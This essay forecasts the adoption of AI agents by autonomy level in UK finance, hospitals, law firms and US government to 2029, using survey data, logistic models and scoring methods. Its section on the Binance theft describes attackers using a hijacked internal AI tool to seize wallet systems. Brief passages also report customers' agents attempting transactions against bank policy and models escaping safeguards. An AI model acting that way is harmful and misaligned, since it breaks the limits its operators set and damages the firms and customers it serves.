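*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, sets out a general theory of slow adoption. It distinguishes inventing a method, such as a language model, from building products with it and from adopting those products. Each stage has its own limits on speed, so faster progress in the laboratory doesn't bring equally fast adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, and they analyse highly consequential tasks separately. Two of their reasons, as summarised by the British magazine Prospect,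 are that hospital tools for predicting conditions such as sepsis often fail in real use, and that self-driving cars took far longer than expected because so many unusual situations arise on the road.

They have since stated the theory's limits more clearly. Narayanan (2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference, that it holds unless a discontinuity occurs, such as AI that improves itself. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that human and organisational change limits the pace more than AI's capabilities do. But they also criticised people who treat existing institutions as fixed, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. If institutions can reform, adoption that is slow in 2026 could be much faster by 2030.

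*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical fields but argues that they understate its impact.

Todd's scoring of AI forecasts, published on 24 October 2026, is a reason to be wary of low estimates. He compared 18 months of progress with forecasts by the public, AI experts, company leaders and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions. Almost everyone had expected too little progress, except the company leaders, who were slightly too optimistic. Todd had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

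Forecasters made their largest errors on what AI can do and came closer on how much people would use it. Most expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. The actual odds were about 1.45 times the forecast odds, within the range of half to double that covered most errors in the tests on the cloud and mobile banking. Most forecasters also expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees there have been none.

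Some forecasts of capability were accurate too. The median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Forecasters underestimated progress on simple computer tasks, which are closer to what agents do. They expected 60%, and the result was 72.6%.

### What the 2026 figures fit

The UK survey gives some support to both views, at different levels of autonomy. The FCA's review described agentic AI as largely absent in previous years. If almost none of the 105 firms that completed the survey had agents two years earlier, firms without agents adopted each level at roughly these rates.

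| Level of autonomy | Share of firms, 2026 | Implied yearly conversion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | 80% | 55% |
| Constrained execution | 46% | 27% |
| Conditional autonomy | 22% | 12% |
| Broad autonomy | 2% | 1% |

Even if none of the 91 firms that did not finish the survey had agents, the rate for agents of any kind would be about 25% a year. A forecaster who applied the cloud's rate to advisory agents in 2024 would have made the mistake Todd describes.

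Narayanan and Kapoor's view fits broad autonomy better. Starting from 2% of firms, highly autonomous agents would take about 26 years to reach half of firms at the logistic slope of EU cloud adoption (0.15), and 10 to 11 years at the slope for AI of any kind in UK finance (0.37). A forecast of "decades" is therefore reasonable only if these agents spread more like the cloud than like other AI.

### The Binance theft

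A large enough loss could slow adoption at any level. On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, partly by hijacking one of its AI tools.

*It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the attack began in June, when an engineer who wanted an AI coding tool clicked a malicious advertisement and installed a tampered program. Binance replaced the computer, but the attackers had learned who worked on the company's wallets. In September they used fake job interviews to get another engineer to download malware disguised as a coding test.

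Constantin (2026) reports in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that on 20 October the attackers used the second engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they ran a malicious script with stolen credentials and, within four minutes, emptied five wallets of 233 million XRP, a cryptocurrency. Reviewing an agent's work the next morning would have been too late to stop the theft.

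Security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the AI tool was the only new element of the Binance theft and that the other steps needed no AI. The attackers seem to have operated the tool from a computer they already controlled, without needing to hide instructions in a document. The theft is therefore better evidence of the damage a hijacked tool can do than of how easily a stranger can hijack one.

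Binance suspended deposits and withdrawals and promised to cover all losses, according to its *Security Incident Update*. It later rebuilt systems and revoked the affected engineers' credentials, Cabral (2026) reported in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*. Customers withdrew a net $4.72 billion, though the exchange said the outflow was stabilising, according to IBTimes UK's *Binance Sees $4.65B Withdrawal Spike After Hack* (2026). By 3 November, about $2.85 billion of the stolen money had been frozen or intercepted, leaving roughly $3.45 billion missing, a loss many mid-sized banks could not absorb.

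Banks became more cautious about agents that autumn, but much of the change came before the theft. Regulators in the US and Europe were already examining agents in mid-October (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Banks Are Embracing AI*). By 23 October, major US banks were restricting customers' agents (Abdullahi, 2026, *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns*), some of which had reportedly tried to make transactions against the banks' policies (Tom's Hardware, *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity*). The day before the theft, *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026) suggested digital identities for agents as part of the answer.

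The clearest sign of firms pulling back after adopting agents is in Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (23 November 2026), which covers banks' own agents. Several of these banks were mid-sized, and they acted after a series of incidents that began as early as June, according to The News International's *S banks go on the defensive for tighter controls against AI agents* (2026). A bank that tightens its controls may give its agents less autonomy, but it still counts as a user.

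Past breaches did not stop the cloud's growth, but a large theft from a bank through prompt injection would probably deter other banks for longer. The known bans on chatbots lasted a median of 21 months, so a pause of one to two years is a reasonable guess. During that time, the theft might halve the adoption rate for agents with broad autonomy but hardly change the rate for agents that only advise.

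### Rough sizes

The table gives each argument a multiplier for the yearly conversion rates of the cloud and mobile services, which are 5 to 11% for low autonomy and 3 to 6% for high autonomy. Each multiplier is a judgement, and the arguments overlap, so the totals are more reliable than the individual rows.

The low-autonomy multipliers combine to about 3, which is within the range for AI of any kind, which spread two to five times as fast as the cloud and mobile banking. This is a cautious estimate compared with the rates for agents at the UK firms, but those firms probably adopted faster than most. The high-autonomy multipliers combine to about 0.5, which gives 1.5 to 3% a year. That is above the 1% implied for broad autonomy so far, but the survey included only two firms with broad autonomy, so the true rate could be anywhere up to about 4%.

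| Argument | Direction | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents arrive in software that firms already use | Faster | 2 | 1.2 |
| Trials are cheap | Faster | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Capability improves within months | Faster | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Rivals, customers and attackers add pressure | Faster | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Errors are actions, and some are irreversible | Slower | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| Prompt injection has no complete remedy | Slower | 0.9 | 0.6 |
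| Responsibility is unsettled | Slower | 0.95 | 0.7 |
| Reviewers cannot keep up | Probably slower | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| Firms check less after launch | Slower for high autonomy | 1 | 0.9 |
| All of the above | Faster for low autonomy, slower for high | About 3 | About 0.5 |
| A large theft through prompt injection, if one happens | Slower for one to two years | About 1 | A further 0.5 |

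## A worked forecast to 2029

UK financial firms are the best place to start, because the Bank of England and FCA's 2026 survey counted how many firms had agents at each level of autonomy. This forecast estimates what share of firms like the 105 that completed the survey will have agents at each level in July 2029. The survey closed on 31 July 2026, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026), so the forecast covers three years. 80% of the firms already had agents for decision support, so that level needs little forecasting.

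### Two methods and two speeds

The forecast takes its slow rate from EU enterprises' adoption of the cloud and its fast rate from UK financial firms' adoption of AI of any kind. The yearly conversion rate is 4.9% in the slow case and 24% in the fast case, and the logistic slopes are 0.15 and 0.37.

In 2026, 22% of firms had agents with conditional autonomy, so the odds were 0.22/0.78 ≈ 0.28. Three years at the slow slope multiply the odds by e^(3 × 0.15) ≈ 1.57, which gives odds of 0.44, or 31% of firms, in 2029. The fast slope multiplies them by e^(3 × 0.37) ≈ 3.03, which gives odds of 0.86, or 46% of firms.

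The constant conversion rate applies to the 78% of firms without such agents. At the slow rate, 78% × 0.951³ ≈ 67% would still be without them in 2029, so 33% would have them. At the fast rate, 78% × 0.76³ ≈ 34% would be without them and 66% would have them.

| Level of autonomy | July 2026 | July 2029, logistic curve (slow to fast) | July 2029, constant conversion (slow to fast) |
|---|---|---|---|
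| Constrained execution | 46% | 57–72% | 54–76% |
| Conditional autonomy | 22% | 31–46% | 33–66% |
| Broad autonomy | 2% | 3–6% | 16–57% |

### Why the methods disagree about broad autonomy

The constant-rate and logistic forecasts roughly agree for constrained execution, but for broad autonomy the constant-rate forecast is five to ten times as high. On a logistic curve, the yearly conversion rate rises with the share of firms already using the technology. When half of firms are users, the rate is 7.5% at the slow slope and 18.5% at the fast one, fairly close to the constant rates of 4.9% and 24%. When only 2% are users, the rate is 0.3% at the slow slope and 0.7% at the fast one.

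The constant rates come from periods when the technology was already common. The slow rate comes from years when 18% to 53% of EU enterprises used the cloud, and the fast rate from years when 58% to 86% of UK financial firms used AI. A firm considering AI in 2024 could copy its rivals, hire people who had used it elsewhere and choose among established suppliers, but one considering broadly autonomous agents in 2026 can do little of this.

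Firms' own plans also favour the logistic curve, which gives 2 to 3% of firms with broadly autonomous agents in 2027. At the fast constant rate, the share would rise from 2% to 26% in the year to July 2027. But no more than 9% of the firms used agents for trades, payments or decisions on customers' loans and claims, or planned to within a year. The comparison is imperfect, because a coding agent that works unattended overnight might count as broadly autonomous without doing any of these things. Even so, such a fast rise is hard to believe when so few firms plan to give agents sensitive work.

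Expected growth in AI use also gives a rough check on the three-year figure. A firm counts as a user if it runs even one agent, so firms with more AI systems are more likely to count. According to the Bank of England, firms in 2024 expected their median number of AI uses to rise from 9 to 21 within three years. If the chance that any one system is broadly autonomous stayed the same, the share of firms with at least one such system would roughly double, from 2% to between 4% and 5%.

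The logistic curve's starting point is also weak, because the 2% figure represents only two firms. If four firms had described an agent as broadly autonomous, the forecast would be 6 to 11% instead of 3 to 6%.

The logistic curve may be too slow for the middle levels, judging by firms' plans. DIGIT reported that agents sent automated messages to customers at 16% of firms, and that firms' plans would raise this to 34% within a year. The fast slope gives only 22%. UK financial firms' earlier plans for AI as a whole proved fairly accurate, which is a reason to expect figures near the top of the logistic range for constrained execution.

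### Widening the range

In past tests, the actual odds were between half and double the forecast odds about 90% of the time. The arguments about agents widen this range because they imply faster adoption at low autonomy and slower adoption at high autonomy.

For constrained execution, multiplying the cloud and mobile banking adoption rates by about 3, a judgment, gives 15% to 33% a year. After three years, those rates lead to adoption by 67% to 84% of firms, while the logistic curve gives 57% to 72%. The central forecast is 70%, which falls within both ranges. Halving and doubling the odds of that forecast gives a range of 54% to 82%, rounded outward to 50% to 85%.

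Conditional autonomy is the hardest level to forecast. If it spreads like low autonomy, the same rates give 52 to 77% of firms. If it spreads like high autonomy, at 1.5 to 3% a year, the result is 26 to 29%. The logistic curve lies between these two cases, and a central forecast of 40% is near its middle. Halving and doubling the odds of that forecast gives 25 to 57%, but the disagreement between the two cases justifies a wider range of 20 to 65%. The range extends below the 2026 figure because some firms may take autonomy away from their agents, as several mid-sized US banks did in 2026.

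For broad autonomy, an adoption rate of 1.5 to 3% a year gives 6 to 11% of firms by 2029, and the logistic curve gives 3 to 6%. The pace so far, about 1% of firms a year, would give 5%, which is a reasonable central forecast. The range is about 1 to 15%, which allows for the errors of past forecasts and for the chance that the 2026 survey's count of two firms was unusually high or low.

Regulators gave firms further reason for caution in November 2026. The FCA expects a firm to show that it understands how autonomous its systems are and what real-time controls they need, even if an outside supplier built them (Albu, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, 2026). The Bank of England warned that agents at different institutions could amplify market swings by responding to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). These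 expectations are a bigger obstacle for an agent that trades than for one that closes low-value fraud alerts.

If a large theft through prompt injection slowed the spread of broad autonomy by half for 18 months, the central forecast for 2029 would fall only from about 5% to about 4%, well within the range.

| Level of autonomy | July 2026 | Central forecast, July 2029 | 80% range | Chance that at least a quarter of firms have it | Chance that at least half do |
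|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained execution | 46% | 70% | 50–85% | 98% | 90% |
| Conditional autonomy | 22% | 40% | 20–65% | 80% | 30% |
| Broad autonomy | 2% | 5% | 1–15% | 4% | 1% |

The chances come from a bell curve fitted to the logarithm of the odds, centred on the forecast, with a spread that matches the range. The smallest chances are rounded up because a range based on two successful technologies probably understates how often extreme outcomes occur.

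### Other institutions

No survey of hospitals, law firms or government sorts agents by autonomy, so forecasts for these sectors start from weaker figures and need wider ranges. The starting figures also don't separate conditional autonomy from the other levels, so the forecasts below cover only agents that act within set rules and agents with broad autonomy.

*Four Digital Transformation Lessons for Healthcare Agentic AI* (McHugh and Higley, 2026) cites a Microsoft study published in December 2025, in which only 3% of health system leaders said they were actively deploying AI agents, while about 75% were running pilots or exploring them. Extending the logistic curve from 3% gives 5 to 10% by July 2029. That is probably too low, because so many health systems were already trying agents, and the share of UK financial firms using agents rose from almost zero to 80% in about two years. A high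 estimate is about 71%, which assumes that 29% of the remaining health systems deploy agents each year, the same rate at which those with fewer than three AI tools reached three.

A central forecast of 30% allows for both failed projects and uses that hospitals refuse. The consultants McHugh and Higley blame failed projects partly on "translation debt", the extra coordination and checking that staff take on when a hospital adds AI to existing work. Hospitals also still refuse some uses outright, as technology leaders at Mass General Brigham and Reid Health told Bruce for *The AI tools health systems still won't deploy* (2026).

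This forecast covers health systems, because smaller providers seem to be moving more slowly. AI use among US health care and social assistance businesses rose from 18.1% in November 2025 to 27.6% in early autumn 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which uses Census Bureau figures. That is a conversion rate of about 13% a year, less than half the rate among health systems.

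**Law firms.** In 2025, 26% of legal organisations used generative AI. If 14 to 26% of the remaining non-users adopt it each year, the range seen among legal organisations and Texas lawyers, 59 to 78% would use it by 2029. In the UK survey, 46 of every 80 firms with agents let them act within set rules. If the same proportion of law firms using generative AI did this, they would make up 34 to 45% of all law firms. Some firms that use generative AI will have no agents, so 35% is a better central estimate. The agents would probably record lawyers' time or update calendars. Agents will start filing documents later, because lawyers are liable for errors.

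**Civilian government.** The forecast covers the 24 largest US agencies and counts an agency as a user if it has even one AI agent in regular use. Their thousands of staff and long lists of AI projects make that more likely, and faster security reviews also help. Slow budgets and contracts delay adoption, and the White House could speed it up or hold it back at all the agencies at once. Chance alone would typically move the count by about two agencies, so the range is wide for such a small group.

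**Classified defence work.** There is no public count of the units that could use agents on classified networks, so forecasting the share that do would be meaningless. A forecaster can instead give the probability that officials will have publicly confirmed an agent in regular use on a secret or top-secret network. Companies got clearance for these networks in May 2026, but officials were still planning the rollout months later. Agents will probably be in use before anybody confirms it. The chance that they are in use by July 2029 is perhaps 80%, but nobody could score that forecast without public confirmation.

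| Setting | What the figure measures | Acts within set rules, July 2029 | Broad autonomy, July 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | Share of US health systems | 30% (10–60%) | 2% (0–8%) |
| Law firms | Share of US law firms like those in the legal surveys | 35% (10–70%) | 2% (0–10%) |
| Civilian government | Share of the 24 largest US agencies | 70% (40–90%) | 5% (0–20%) |
| Classified defence work | Chance of public confirmation | 65% | 10% |

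The ranges in brackets are meant to contain the outcome about 80% of the time. The figure for government is the highest mainly because agencies are so large. A forecast for the share of federal offices using such agents would be far lower.

The forecast for customers' agents at US banks needs a different method, because the logistic curve can't start from zero. Suppose that at the end of 2026 none of the 25 largest US banks lets a customer's outside agent start payments without the customer confirming each one. At the rate for high autonomy, 1.5 to 3% a year, 3 to 6% of these banks, or about one, would allow it after two years. A forecast of 10%, or two or three banks, by 31 December 2028 is more reasonable, because some large banks are open to vetted agents.

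### Updating the forecast

A forecaster should decide in advance which results would change the forecast, because almost any result can seem to confirm it afterwards. Each of the five observations below has a date or a deadline for checking it.

| When to check | Observation | What it would change |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2027 | The US government's inventory of AI uses for 2026 | If the share of uses labelled "high-impact" rises well above 12%, raise the forecast for civilian agencies |
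| 31 December 2027 | Whether the FCA has settled how firms should identify customers' agents and check their authority | Clear rules would raise the forecast for payments and broad autonomy |
| 31 December 2027 | Eurostat's figure for cloud use in 2027 | The slow slope implies about 60%; a figure of 65% would raise the slope for those two years to about 0.26 |
| Autumn 2028 | The next Bank of England and FCA survey | The central forecast implies about 62% for constrained execution, 33% for conditional autonomy and 4% for broad autonomy |
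| 31 December 2028 | The account terms of the 25 largest US banks | More than five banks allowing agents' payments would suggest that the liability problem is easing |

The FCA plans a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). It also plans an Agentic Policy Sprint with firms and technology providers, but Albu gives no date for it. The FCA is posting updates on its page *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026).

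EU-wide results on businesses' use of technology come out by the end of each survey year, according to Statistics Austria's *ICT usage in enterprises* (2025). The recent cloud figures are for 2023 and 2025, so the next are probably due in late 2027.

The UK survey is the most important observation, but it won't run in 2029. Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) describes it as biennial, so the next editions should come in 2028 and 2030. A forecaster can estimate the 2029 figure by averaging the log odds of the 2028 and 2030 figures.

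Suppose the 2028 survey finds conditional autonomy at 45% of 120 firms. This result is invented, to show the calculation. The central forecast of 40% for 2029 implied a slope of 0.29 and a figure of 33% for 2028. The invented result implies a slope of:

[ln(0.45/0.55) − ln(0.22/0.78)] / 2 ≈ 0.53

The forecaster should weight the old slope and the new slope of 0.53 equally, which gives a slope of 0.41. This weighting is a judgement, but a reasonable one for a survey of 120 firms, where sampling error alone is about 9 percentage points either way. Different firms may also have answered. More fintechs would raise the figure, for example, since they led traditional institutions by 47% to 30% in adopting advanced AI, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026).

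One more year at that slope multiplies the odds of 0.82 by e^0.41 ≈ 1.51, which gives 1.23, so the central forecast for July 2029 rises from 40% to 55%. Halving and doubling the odds gives a range of 38% to 71%. The range is still wide with only a year left because even short forecasts sometimes missed badly in the past tests.

### Four common mistakes

Each of these mistakes can produce a precise but badly wrong forecast.

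| Mistake | What the forecaster does | Forecast it produces for 2029 | Forecast without the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing depths | Uses the 80% of firms with any agents as the start for broad autonomy | 86–92% | 3–6% |
| Trusting stated plans | Assumes that agents for customer messages will keep growing as fast as firms plan for the next year | 79% | About 38% if a third of the plans come true |
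| Taking industry surveys at face value | Treats the Cloud Security Alliance's 58% of firms with "autonomous" agents as broad autonomy | 68–81% | 3–6% |
| Assuming that everyone adopts in the end | Uses a ceiling of 100% for constrained execution when the true ceiling is 80% | 57–72% | 54–64% |

Different depths of adoption are easy to confuse because headlines rarely give the depth. The Microsoft study found 3% of health system leaders deploying agents, and a few months later Garewal reported that 81% of US doctors used AI in 2026. Someone comparing the two figures might wrongly conclude that hospitals had rushed to adopt agents. The 81% mostly reflects doctors using AI for drafting and research, while the 3% refers to agents in a hospital's own systems.

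If all plans for customer messages were carried out, the odds of adoption would rise by a factor of 2.7 in one year. If only a third of the planned increase happened, as happened among people who told the Federal Reserve they would start mobile banking, the factor would be about 1.5. After three years of compounding, the two forecasts would differ by 41 percentage points. UK firms' plans have proved more reliable than those mobile banking plans, so the actual figure may fall between the two. But plans for one year are weak evidence about the two years after it, and most of the error comes from assuming the same growth for all three.

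Industry surveys of hospitals need the same care. *Imprivata Report Reveals 72% of Healthcare Organizations Run Unapproved AI* (Pennic, 2026) reports that 88% of healthcare organisations were preparing for autonomous agents, but Imprivata sells identity and access software, and "preparing" could mean only holding a meeting. *Innovaccer-CHIME 2030 Survey Reveals AI Will Automate Nearly Two-Thirds of Administrative Work* (Pennic, 2026) describes a survey of 73 health system leaders in which the front-runners expected to automate about 62% of administrative tasks by 2030. The survey was done for Innovaccer, a software supplier, and CHIME, an association of health IT executives, and the 62% is a stated plan. These surveys still show what suppliers are trying to sell, and a forecaster can compare later editions of the same survey with each other.

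A wrong adoption ceiling is the least serious error in a forecast to 2029, but it matters much more in a longer one. A small broker with nothing for an agent to do will never become a user, however good agents get. In Cyprus, for example, cloud use has stalled at just over half of enterprises.

### Scoring the forecast

The yes-or-no statements are the easiest to score. Suppose, again with invented figures, that in July 2029 60% of firms have constrained execution, 45% have conditional autonomy and 3% have broad autonomy. The statement that at least half of firms would have constrained execution had a 90% chance and came true, so its penalty is (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01. The statement that at least a quarter would have conditional autonomy had an 80% chance and also came true, so its penalty is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. The statement that at least half would have it had a 30% chance and was false, so its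 penalty is 0.3² = 0.09. The Brier score is the average of these penalties, about 0.05. A forecaster who gave every statement a 50% chance would score 0.25.

The statements about broad autonomy are almost certainly false, so scoring them with the others would make almost any forecast look good. They are still worth scoring separately, because a forecaster who gave them a 30% chance would be seriously wrong.

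One common way to score an 80% range is to add its width to ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it, so lower scores are better. If conditional autonomy reaches 45%, the range of 20 to 65% scores 45 and the unwidened logistic range of 31 to 46% scores 15, since both contain the outcome. If it reaches 60%, the wide range still scores 45, but the narrow one scores 15 + 10 × 14 = 155. The wider range is therefore better only if outcomes outside the narrow one are fairly common, as they were in the tests on the cloud and mobile banking.

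The score should also be compared with those of two simpler forecasts, one that assumes no change from 2026 and one that uses the plain logistic curve without adjusting for how agents differ. If the adjusted forecast does worse than the plain curve, the multipliers for agents probably added nothing. One survey can't settle whether they helped, because a single cause, such as a large theft or a much safer model, could move all three levels of autonomy at once.
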